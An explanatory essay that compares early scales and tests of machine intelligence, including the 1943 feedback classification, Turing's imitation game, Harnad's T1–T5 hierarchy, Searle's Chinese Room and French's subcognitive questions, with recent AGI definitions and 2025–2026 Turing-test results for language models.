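# Early scales of machine intelligence and how they compare with later definitions of AGI

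## What a scale of machine intelligence is made of

A scale of machine intelligence is an ordered set of levels or stages into which researchers sort machines. Scientists and essayists have drawn up such scales since 1943, more than half a century before the first recorded use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Most definitions of AGI describe a machine that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The scales measure different things, so the same machine can rank high on one and low on another.

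The chess program Stockfish beats every human player but cannot read a letter, so we can't rank it above or below people until we settle what we are comparing. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) described an early form of this puzzle in *The Universal Robot*. His university, Carnegie Mellon, had produced two desk-sized computers that played among the world's top 100 when someone typed in the moves, yet the robotics of the day could offer only a complex and unreliable machine for finding and moving the pieces. Moravec roughly estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and theorem-proving, and a million times less capable at seeing and moving. The exact size of the last figure is unreliable because it seems to rest on a bold extrapolation from the retina to the whole brain, but how the machine compares with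 people still depends on the task.

### Criterion, threshold, reference class and the thing ranked

A scale of machine intelligence has four parts. The criterion is the property that determines a machine's level. The threshold is the value of that property at which one level ends and the next begins. The reference class is what machines are compared with, such as an average adult, the best human or a lizard. The fourth part is what the scale ranks, which may be a single system, a phase of the whole field or a type of design.

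The criterion for a scale of machine intelligence is partly a matter of choice. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) sorted the behaviour of machines and animals by whether it had a goal and whether feedback guided it towards that goal. They admitted that each of their divisions singles out one interesting feature arbitrarily, and that they could equally have split behaviour into linear and non-linear, or continuous and discontinuous. They kept their own scheme partly because it picked out predictive behaviour, which they thought would suggest increasingly difficult tests for organisms. Others, with different purposes, have used criteria outside the machine. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" by its effect on society, as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural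 or industrial revolution.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether the criterion should be what a machine does or how it does it. Rosenblueth and colleagues looked only at an object's inputs and outputs. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI", likewise want definitions to concern capabilities and not processes, so a machine need not think as people do, or be conscious, to qualify. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, objects that nobody can infer from a success how the machine achieved it. A program may pass a test by a method that works for nothing else. For example, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence, but the programs that won did so by searching a tree of moves and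 counter-moves.

Human abilities tend to be correlated, so one skill is a reasonably good guide to a person's others. Intelligence tests include vocabulary because it roughly indicates a child's other abilities. But a programmer can give a machine a large vocabulary, or the ability to play chess, without giving it other abilities.

*Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001), by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, gives a partial reply to Roitblat's objection. There are always more ways to reproduce a fragment of what a mind does, such as playing chess, than to reproduce all of it, so a broader test is harder to pass with a trick. Harnad did not think that any outward test could prove that a machine has a mind; for that, he wrote, one would have to be the machine. How much Roitblat's objection matters probably depends on what the scale is for. An employer who wants to know which jobs a machine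 can do today may not care about its methods, but someone who wants to predict how it will handle a new task should care a good deal.

Thresholds come in two sorts. Some are yes or no, such as whether signals from the goal correct the behaviour. Others are points on a continuous measure, which the author has to choose. Morris and colleagues place theirs at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, with a top level for systems that outperform every human. Their table puts Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at the 99th-percentile level and Stockfish at the top one. The percentile cutoffs are conventions, since nothing in particular happens to a program as it passes from the 89th percentile to the 90th. For systems that do many things, the author must also choose how many of the tasks a system must pass at a given level. Morris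 and colleagues decline to fix this number. They expect a very high percentage, though short of 100, since individual people's abilities are uneven too and we still call them generally intelligent.

A machine's level on a scale depends partly on the reference class, the group it is compared with. Above their lowest level, Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill: for English writing, people who are literate and fluent in English. This is a demanding comparison, since a chess program that loses to an average club player would still beat most adults, who play badly or not at all. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also from Google DeepMind, propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at "a well-educated adult".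 The statistician I. J. Good, in a 1965 definition that Roitblat quotes, set a much higher bar with an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Machines can also be compared with other animals. Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, matched robots to lizards, mice and monkeys on the way to humans, and Harnad allowed that each species could have its own ladder of tests.

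Even a definition that mentions humans may not fully specify the comparison. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) finds three things missing from the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, at which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Recent scales differ on the conditions. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to work from the same instructions with the same tools. Morris and colleagues think the right conditions may vary by task. They suggest judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who already has modern driver assistance.

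Scales also differ in what they rank. Burnell and colleagues rank a whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the inner workings and because a score for the bare model would reveal little about the product people use. They concede the drawback that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Rosenblueth and colleagues ranked kinds of behaviour, so a single animal can appear in several of their classes. Others rank designs, for example by whether a system can rewrite its own code. Moravec's four generations of robots are phases of a field, each assigned to its own decade, which makes his scale a forecast that can turn out wrong. In 1991 he expected the first generation of "universal robots" between about 2000 and 2010, but by 2003 he was writing of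 2020.

### Performance, generality and autonomy

Three properties come up again and again as criteria, and an ordinary letter from a landlord is enough to illustrate them.

Performance is how well a system does a task. A grammar checker that catches nine mistakes in ten performs better than one that catches half, and you can judge both against a human proofreader.

Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can do. A grammar checker can't help a tenant work out whether the rent is overdue, as the landlord claims. A chatbot that can correct the tenant's reply, explain the relevant clause in the lease, add up the payments and translate all of this for a flatmate is much more general, even if a specialist program would do each task better. Researchers call a system that is competent in only one task or field "narrow AI".

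Autonomy is how far a system acts without human direction. A program that underlines a misspelt word and leaves the user to correct it has very little autonomy. An assistant that opens a letter, decides what to answer and sends the reply has a lot, even if the reply is bad.

A system can rank high on one of these properties and low on another. A car that drives itself anywhere would have full autonomy, but Morris and colleagues would still class it as narrow. In their account, greater capability makes greater autonomy possible but does not require it. People may have good reasons to limit a capable system's autonomy, for example because a learner driver needs practice, sensors can fail, or they enjoy driving.

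Morris and colleagues rate performance and generality separately, on a grid with performance down the side and generality across the top. Stockfish goes in the "Superhuman" row and the "Narrow" column. The ChatGPT of 2023 goes in the "General" column but only in the "Emerging" row, for systems equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. Neither program ranks above the other, because each is ahead on a different axis. Anyone who uses a single scale has to decide how much skill at chess counts relative to skill at reading letters, and it is hard to see what would make one weighting correct.

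Generality is the most difficult of the three properties. Morris and colleagues give it only two values, narrow and general, and leave open which tasks should count. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, uses five degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the earlier paper on this point.

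More degrees do not help much, though, if people mean different things by "generality". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) counts eight notions of generality in machine learning. One is the number of tasks a system can already perform, and another is whether developers could train it for any task. A scale based on the first notion would rank a system that performs two hundred tasks above one that performs ten but can learn any other task from a single example. A scale that tests learning would reverse the order.

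### The classifications in order of date

The criteria in the older classifications include feedback, computing power, Good's distance above the cleverest human, and likeness to a person. Likeness to a person is the idea behind the test that Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question of whether machines can think. Later, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the engineer J. Storrs Hall and the philosopher David Chalmers defined levels of machine intelligence around or above the human level. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj borrowed stages from child psychology, and Arend Hintze, who studies the evolution of artificial minds, sorted systems by what they remember and model.

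The definitions of AGI start with one by the physicist Mark Gubrud in 1997 and continue with those in a 2007 book that Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin, the 2018 charter of the company OpenAI, and a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, an online list, labels each definition by the kind of criterion it uses: processes, generality, performance or impacts. Many have more than one label.

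| Year | Author or work | What a machine's level depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Rosenblueth and colleagues | Whether behaviour has a goal, whether feedback corrects it, and how much it predicts |
| 1950 | Turing | Whether a judge who exchanges text with a machine and a person can tell which is which |
| 1965 | Good | Whether the machine far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity |
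| 1991–2003 | Moravec | Computing power, matched to the nervous systems of animals and humans |
| 1993 | Vinge | Whether a superhuman mind is only faster than ours or also better |
| 2000 | Harnad | How much of a person the machine reproduces, from a fragment to everything observable |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky | How the ability of a self-improving system compares with a human's |
| 2006 | Goertzel and Bugaj | Stage of mental development, on the model of childhood |
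| 2007 | Hall | Where ability falls below, within or above the human range |
| 2010 | Chalmers | Whether ability is at human level, beyond it or far beyond it |
| 2016 | Hintze | Memory, a model of other minds, and self-awareness |
| | **Definitions of AGI** | |
| 1997 | Gubrud | Brain-like complexity and speed, general knowledge, and use wherever an operation would need human intelligence |
| 2007 | Goertzel and Pennachin | Self-understanding, self-control, and the ability to solve problems unknown at the system's creation |
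| 2018 | OpenAI charter | Autonomy, and better results than humans in most economically valuable work |
| 2019 | Chollet | How efficiently a system acquires new skills |
| 2023 | Morris and colleagues | Percentile of skilled adults, for narrow and general systems separately |
| 2025 | *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* | For AI agents, the range of tasks mastered |
| 2025 | *A Definition of AGI* | Score from 0% to 100% on tests of human cognitive abilities |
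| 2026 | Burnell and colleagues | Separate scores for ten mental faculties, against a sample of adults |

"Early" here mainly means work from before AGI became a common term in the late 2000s. Chalmers and Hintze wrote after that, but their scales belong with the older ones because they use the same criteria. Harnad's essay is dated 2000, the year of its journal issue.

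## Levels by feedback and prediction, 1943

Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist at Harvard Medical School, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Julian Bigelow, an engineer who worked with Wiener, wrote the oldest of these classifications. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a dissertation on purpose in living things, traces the main ideas of their paper to wartime research that Wiener and Bigelow did on artillery and the behaviour of aircraft. An anti-aircraft gunner has to aim at the place where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives, which may be why prediction comes last in the classification.

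To describe animals and machines in the same terms, Rosenblueth and colleagues defined an object's output as any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input as any outside event that modifies it in any way. They defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. By this definition a falling stone behaves, and they admitted that such a broad term is useful only once subdivided. They divided it with four yes-or-no questions, each asked only about behaviour that got a yes to the previous one, and then with a count.

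### The four questions and the count

The first division is between active and passive behaviour. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy of its output, even if it took in that energy earlier and stored it. A thrown stone is passive because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive because it steers with its wings but uses energy that stays in the air around it.

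Rosenblueth and colleagues called active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event, as when a torpedo hits a ship. A roulette wheel has no goal, since its makers designed it to be random. A clock has no goal either, because its hands do not move towards any final position, even though people build clocks for a purpose. A gun's owner can fire it at a target or at random, so hitting a target is not a goal of the gun itself. They thought some machines were purposeful in themselves, such as a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism.

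Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow conceded that "may be interpreted," in their definition of purposeful behavior, is vague, but they kept the idea of purpose because of voluntary movement. Someone who lifts a glass of water to drink chooses the goal and does not command particular muscles in a particular order. They thought physiologists had made so little progress in explaining voluntary action because stimulating the motor regions of the brain sets off a movement without a purpose.

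Rosenblueth and colleagues divided purposeful behavior by whether it uses feedback. Engineers use the word broadly when some of a machine's output returns to it as input, as in certain amplifiers. Rosenblueth and colleagues meant negative feedback, in which the distance between the object and its goal controls what the object does next. The homing torpedo steers by this kind of error signal. A snake striking at a frog does not, because the strike is over before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. Nor does a machine that can't detect light but has been aimed at a lamp.

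"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which would seem to leave nothing in the snake's class, purposeful behaviour without feedback. Nahas suggests that the two can be reconciled because a signal from the goal only starts the snake's strike, whereas signals keep correcting the torpedo all the way.

Feedback can also go wrong. A light-seeking machine that turns too sharply overshoots, receives a stronger signal in the opposite direction, overshoots further and finally misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. The patient's hand is steady at rest but swings more and more widely as it carries a glass of water to the mouth, until the water spills. They suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to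 control the feedback in purposeful movement. Thinking about machines had led them to a hypothesis about brains, which is probably the best argument for classifying the two together.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called feedback-guided behaviour "teleological". Philosophers had used the word for explanations in terms of purpose, and it had fallen into disrepute because it seemed to require a later event, the goal, to cause an earlier one. A torpedo guided by feedback responds to its current error, so no future event has to cause its behaviour.

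The last yes-or-no question is whether the behaviour is predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, and nothing suggests that it works out where a moving source will be next, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be. Prediction requires the animal or machine to tell apart at least two coordinates, one of time and one of space, so its senses limit what it can predict. In their view, a bloodhound on a trail predicts nothing, because smell gives it only distance.

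Predictive behaviour is ranked by order, the number of paths that the animal or machine must foresee. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction because it needs to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction because the thrower must foresee the paths of both target and stone. Rosenblueth and colleagues gave shooting with a sling or a bow and arrow as examples of higher orders, but did not list what the shooter must foresee. Presumably the shooter must also predict the motion of the weapon, such as how the sling will swing before the release or how the bow will drive the arrow. Without offering experimental evidence, they thought it likely that a rat or a dog cannot make a third- or fourth-order prediction, and possible that humans can reach quite high orders.

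The order of prediction is the only part of the tree with more than two values, so it is the only part that forms a scale with several levels.

### Animals and machines in one tree

Rosenblueth and colleagues put a cat in the same class as a machine that steers towards the future position of its target. They held that the broad classes of behaviour are the same in machines and living things, and that no qualitative difference between the two had yet appeared. They did find differences in narrow classes. No machine of 1943 could write a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary, and no animal rolls on wheels or transmits by radio.

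The likeness does not extend to internal structure. A human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods, which work side by side. A television receiver of the time used the equivalent of a single cone, which scanned the image at a rate of about 20 million per second. In 1945, in a passage Nahas quotes, two of the three made the general point that different physical structures can give the same output for the same input.

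"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" never uses the word "intelligence". Its tree of behaviours has no branch for learning, and Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow expected that a robot built at the time would have only rudimentary learning and memory. The tree also doesn't specify a group to compare a machine with, whereas the judge in Turing's conversation test, who also relies only on behaviour, compares the machine with a person.

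### Taylor's objection and the reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, thought that these definitions were far too broad. If behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, then a static object, such as a lamp post on a busy street, shows behaviour when other things move around it.

His objection to the definition of a goal is more serious. The definition relies on a "definite correlation" with another object but leaves "correlation" undefined, and in ordinary use the word means only that two things are related to each other. A firework that burns its own powder and lands on a neighbour's roof is active and ends in a definite spatial relation to the roof, so on this reading we may interpret it as having aimed for the roof. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without implicitly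 bringing in human purposes.

Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, appeared straight after Taylor's objection in the October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*. They remarked that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their earlier paper. According to Nahas, they responded by widening the class of purposeful things to include passive behaviour, with a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. An ordinary roulette wheel had been their first example of a machine without a purpose. They also rebuked Taylor for offering no account of purpose himself. He accepted the rebuke in a rejoinder and explained purpose in terms of belief and desire. He used "belief" loosely, so that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold, even if he never thought about it.

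The main question is whether an outside observer can identify purpose from behaviour. The 1943 definition doesn't seem to match what people mean by the word, since few would say a compass has a purpose. Nahas makes the related criticism that an artefact has a purpose only because somebody made it or uses it, so the example of machines cannot explain the purposes of living things.

The definition's breadth is less of a problem when it is used to sort behaviour. The label "purposeful" separates very little, so the classification has to rely mostly on feedback, which we can test for by moving the target and watching whether the object changes course. A homing torpedo passes this test and the firework fails it. But a compass needle also passes, since it will follow a magnet round a table, and Taylor would want to exclude such things.

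### A thermostat, a chess program and a language model

The tree dates from 1943, so it is worth trying on later machines. A language model, the program behind chatbots, learns from a great deal of text to predict the next word. It appears twice in the table because its place in the tree depends on how people use it.

| Question | Thermostat and furnace | Chess program | Language model writing one reply | Language model repairing code until it passes tests |
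|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Purposeful? | Yes: the set temperature | Yes: checkmate | Unclear | Yes: every test passes |
| Feedback from the goal? | Yes | Yes, after each move | Not during the reply | Yes, after each test run |
| Predictive? | No, in a simple model | Yes | Only if we drop the requirement of space | Only if we drop the requirement of space |
| Order of prediction | None | Two, or as many as the moves it looks ahead | Undefined | Undefined |

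The thermostat is the easiest case, although its classification depends on where we draw the boundary. A thermostat and furnace together are active because the furnace burns its own fuel. The thermostat alone may be just a metal strip that bends with the warmth of the room, in which case it is passive because all the energy for bending comes from the input.

The chess program gets through all four questions, but its order of prediction depends on what we count. If we count the separate things whose paths the program must foresee, there are two, its own play and its opponent's. A program that beats the world champion would then make second-order predictions, the same as someone who throws a stone at a running rabbit. If we instead count every move that depends on an earlier one, a program that looks twenty moves ahead would make a twentieth-order prediction. But then a program that searches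 deeply and judges positions badly would rank above a stronger one that searches less. Rosenblueth and colleagues gave too few examples to settle which count they meant.

A language model is already hard to classify at the feedback level. Each word it writes goes back in as input for the next. This is feedback in the engineers' broad sense, but the returning words don't measure the distance to a goal. If the same model repairs a program, runs the tests and reads which ones still fail, the failures are an error signal much like the torpedo's. This puts the model in a different class, although the model itself hasn't changed. A language model does little besides predict, but text has an order and no spatial dimension, so strictly speaking its predictions fall outside the 1943 definition.

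If we waive that requirement, the code-repairing model falls in the same class as the chess program and the cat, and the tree separates them further only by an ill-defined count. The tree doesn't measure skill, so a program that loses to children at chess is classed with one that never loses. It doesn't measure range either. A language model could now draft a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary, which is a large change since 1943, but its place in the tree stays the same because Rosenblueth and colleagues treated dictionary-writing as a narrow class and did not sort the narrow classes.

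The economist Kenneth Boulding (1956) proposed a longer scale in *General Systems Theory*, as a guide to gaps in scientific theory. Its nine levels run from static structures through clockworks, thermostats, cells, plants, animals, humans and social organizations to a last level for the unknowable. The thermostat is at level three because it uses information to maintain a set temperature. Boulding places "teleological" behaviour only at level six, with animals that respond to an inner picture of their surroundings, whereas the 1943 tree already counts a thermostat with its furnace as teleological. Level seven adds self-consciousness and speech, the ability to produce, absorb and interpret symbols. Boulding thought that adequate theories reached only to about level four, and he found it almost inconceivable that people should build a machine that would make a poem. Language models now write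 poems, which would put them somewhere near level seven if they interpret symbols as well as produce them, but they do not maintain or reproduce themselves as a level-four cell does. Boulding held that each level in a sense incorporates all those below it, so a system with part of level seven and almost nothing of level four does not fit his scale.

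## Levels by how hard a machine is to tell from a person

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed his test seven years after Rosenblueth and colleagues published their tree. In 2000, Harnad expanded the test into a scale of five levels. At each higher level, a machine must be indistinguishable from a person in more ways.

### Turing's game and his forecast

Turing began with a party game. A man and a woman sit in another room, and an interrogator tries to work out from their typed answers which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place, so that it had to pass for a human being, and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

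Typing hides the players' looks and voices, which Turing thought irrelevant, and the interrogator may ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer to the sum comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. Turing probably made the error on purpose, since he later explained that a machine playing the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes so that its accuracy did not give it away.

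Turing admitted that the game puts machines at a disadvantage. A person pretending to be a computer would fail at once, because people are slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, and a machine might likewise lose because it thinks very differently from people. He replied that this need not trouble us if some machine does play well. Playing well therefore counts in a machine's favour, but playing badly does not show that it can't think.

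In 1950, Turing expected that by about 2000 programmers would be able to make a computer play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling it from a person after five minutes of questions. He thought the computer would need to store about a billion binary digits (some 125 megabytes), half his estimate for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

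Turing set no strict pass mark, as *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) points out. The 70% that later writers have often treated as one comes from his forecast about the state of computing. In a 1952 BBC broadcast he guessed that a machine would need at least a hundred years to pass the unrestricted test, which suggests that he thought of the 1950 figures as an intermediate milestone.

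### Harnad's five levels

Harnad regretted that Turing had called his test a game. He thought Turing was really proposing a scientific method, in which building a machine that can do what people do, and understanding how it does it, gives a possible explanation of how people do it. His scale therefore ranks machines as theories of the mind, and he ordered the levels by how many rival theories would fit the evidence at each one.

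An abacus, a pocket calculator and a clerk with a pencil can all add, so if we know only that people can add, we learn very little about what happens in their heads. If a theory must also explain why people make more slips when they are tired, how they count coins by touch and how they can say what a sum is for, we can rule out most candidates. Philosophers say that evidence "underdetermines" a theory when several theories fit it equally well.

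The lowest level, t1, is for machines that reproduce a fragment of what people do, such as playing chess. The small "t" stands for "toy". Anyone can tell such a machine from a person by asking it to do something else. Turing's early version of the game, described in 1948, belongs here because the judge only played chess, against a program and a person.

T2 is the level of the usual Turing test, in which a machine and a person exchange only words. Harnad called it the "pen-pal" version and made it much harder than a party game, because a T2 machine must be able to correspond like a real person for a lifetime, with many different people. He thought that fooling 70% of people once had no scientific meaning. He also objected that passing a machine because people mistook it for a human about half the time would make the test a kind of opinion poll, which Turing himself had rejected as a way to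 find out what thinking is. Harnad compared machines with people in general, so he required conversation, which almost everyone can manage, but not grandmaster-level chess, which most people can't play.

A T3 machine is a robot that can do everything at T2 and everything a person's body can do in the world. For example, it must be able to go outside, see whether the moon is up and come back to report. It does not need to look like a person, although Harnad counted facial expressions as something a person does. Most later definitions of AGI do not require physical skills.

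At T4 the machine's internal workings must also match a person's. Surgeons could swap parts of any scale between the two, but the machine's parts would still be synthetic. The border between T3 and T4 is blurred, and Harnad was unsure on which side blushing belongs. At T5 the machine is made of the same biological molecules as a person, and no physical difference between them can be detected. The only remaining disagreement might be between physicists whose final theories fit all the data equally well.

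Harnad placed all the mind-modelling work of his day at t1 and expected it to stay there for the foreseeable future. He thought existing robots were closer to inanimate matter than to simple animals such as molluscs.

Harnad chose T3 as the target for cognitive science, partly because of a thought experiment. In it, you learn that engineers built nine people who have been your close friends for forty years. Three match people only in what they do, and do not bleed. Three also match on the inside but have synthetic parts, so they bleed the wrong kind of blood. The last three match down to the molecule. Harnad asked which of the nine you could safely deprive of their civil rights, and he expected everyone to answer "none". He concluded that differences above T3 don't affect whether something has a mind. Brain research may give clues about how to build a T3 machine, but only the machine's behaviour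 can show whether the clues were right.

The story is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone might refuse to take rights away from any of the nine for fear of making a terrible mistake, without being confident that all nine have minds. Harnad conceded in a footnote that we would also hesitate to switch off a lifelong T2 pen-pal that turned out to be just a computer, even though he thought such a pen-pal would have no mind. If he was right, the same reluctance could mislead us about the robots.

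### Searle's Chinese Room

Harnad's reason for denying a mind to the computer pen-pal came from the philosopher John Searle. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) distinguished two views of what computers can contribute to the study of the mind. According to weak AI, a computer is a powerful tool, for example for testing hypotheses more precisely. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program literally understands things, and the program explains how people understand them. Others later used "strong AI" to mean human-level AI, which describes a machine's ability rather than whether it has a mind.

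Searle's example of strong AI was the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, whose program answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burnt and storms out without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger would say no, although the story leaves this out. Schank's program could answer such questions because it had general information about restaurants. Supporters of strong AI said the program understood the story.

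Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he recognizes the symbols only by shape. People outside treat one batch as a story, another as questions, and the symbols he hands out as answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

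According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rule book and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. A defender can say that the man now has two subsystems in his head, one of which understands Chinese. Searle argued that the only ground for saying so is that the man's answers would pass a Turing test, and whether passing is enough is the point in dispute.

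I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine might manage this feat of memory, but no human could, and it is hard to know how far to trust our intuitions about a man who could. Harnad granted that it was logically possible for following the rules to create a second mind in the man's head, but he found it much more sensible to give up the idea that running a program makes a mind.

Another reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle remarked that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that understanding takes more than handling symbols. He then imagined taking the computer's place inside the robot. Unknown to him, some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he still only matches symbols by their shapes.

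In the "brain simulator reply", a program copies the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responded by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each connection in the brain. He thought that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the pipes would copy the pattern of the brain's activity without the chemistry and physics that produce understanding. He did not think that only brains could produce understanding, and he left open whether an artificial device could.

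Some of Searle's critics argued that we know other people understand Chinese only because of how they behave, so we should judge computers the same way. He replied that he was asking what we are claiming when we say that someone understands, not how we know it.

Harnad agreed with Searle only about machines that reach T2 by computation alone. He concluded that such a machine would have no mind, even if its pen-pals never noticed. One would normally have to be a machine to know whether it has a mind. But supporters of strong AI held that any device running the right program has one, whatever it is made of, so Searle could run the program himself and report what it is like, and he reported that he understood nothing.

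In Harnad's view, Searle's Chinese room argument does not apply to a T3 robot, because the robot needs sensors and motors, and a person can't do their work by following rules. This also weakens Searle's answer to the robot reply. When Searle imagines himself inside the robot's head, he does only the computer's share of the work, so his failure to understand leaves open whether the whole robot understands. He could answer the systems reply by memorizing the rule book, but he can't take over the work of the sensors and motors that way.

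Harnad also preferred robots because he thought words ultimately get their meaning from how we interact with the things they refer to. A T2 machine would have to write convincingly about such things for decades, so he suspected that only a machine with T3 abilities could pass T2. He imagined a pen-pal who encloses a photograph and asks about the blue object in it, a question that a computer without sensors could not answer. Chatbots can now answer such questions. Harnad would count a machine that takes in images as a computer with sensors, but it is debatable whether a chatbot has sensors when the user's camera has already turned the scene into numbers.

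### French's objection that the test is too hard

Harnad wanted a harder test than Turing's, but French argued in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000) that Turing's was already too hard to be useful. He compared it to a test in which a committee certifies people as strong if they can lift a 5,000-pound rock with their bare hands. Critics worry that somebody might lift it by a trick, so the committee raises the weight to 25 tonnes. Anyone who passed would certainly be strong, but no one will ever lift either rock, so neither test can show how strong anybody is.

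French's argument relies on "subcognitive" questions, which draw on associations people build up over a lifetime without noticing. He would ask how good "Flugly" is as a name for a glamorous actress or for a teddy bear, or how good dry leaves are as hiding places. Before the test, the interrogator puts a long list of such questions to a large random sample of the population the human player comes from. She then asks both players the same questions and picks as the human the one whose answers are statistically closer to the sample's.

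Some of the questions directly test whether a player has a human body. French asked whether a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels more like a slap on the backside, cold soup in the mouth or a foot waking up after being asleep, among other things. Everyone he asked chose the foot. He also suggested asking the players to press their palms together, fold down both middle fingers and try to part the other fingertips one pair at a time. The ring fingers won't separate because of a quirk of human muscles that nobody would have reason to build into a robot.

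French argued that Turing's test can already detect differences in bodies as well as minds, so a T3 test that removes the screen is unnecessary. He also took T3 to require that the machine look like a person, which Harnad did not ask for. The two largely agreed that a machine would need something like a human body and human experience to pass T2. Harnad saw this as a reason to build robots, while French concluded that Turing had designed a test of "culturally oriented human intelligence", which perfectly intelligent people from another culture would fail.

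French's argument against machines now has a gap. He was right that nobody could program in the answers to an endless list of such questions, but a language model does not need them programmed in. It learns associations from text by people who have smelled bread and hidden in leaves, so it may rate both much as they do. His procedure would be a good way to test this. In some support of French, *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes a 2025 test among rock climbers in which a language model got the facts and slang of climbing right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

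### Tests of language models in 2025 and 2026

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a game close to Turing's with two separate groups of participants. Each interrogator messaged a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes on a split screen, then chose the one who seemed human. According to *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), a later project that reuses the conversations, 284 people took part and each completed eight rounds.

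| Machine | Interrogators chose it as the human | Interrogators were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions | 56% | 44% |
| ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% |

The first two models easily beat Turing's forecast of 70% correct identifications, about 25 years late. His guess about storage was much less accurate. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so even at one binary digit each, it would need more than 400 times the storage he allowed.

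ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came within seven points of the 70% threshold, so meeting it in a five-minute conversation with an ordinary interrogator can't be very difficult. Jones and Bergen used a stricter standard, under which a machine passes if interrogators choose it at least about as often as they choose the real person.

If people could not tell a machine from a human, they would choose it as the human about half the time. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 much more often than the real person, so something about its messages must have differed from what people write. An interrogator who knew this could have been right 73% of the time by always choosing the player who seemed less human. GPT-4.5 was very good at seeming human, but it did not meet Harnad's standard of being indistinguishable from a person.

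Segersven and Henttonen gave their judges more time, with games lasting between 30 and 100 minutes. They ran their test in Finnish in May 2026 and expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse than in English because it had presumably seen much less Finnish text. Of the 66 people who registered, 36 completed a game, each acting as judge in one conversation and as the human respondent in another. Jones and Bergen had written their models' instructions themselves, but Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own and added only that its answers should be about as long as the human's. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

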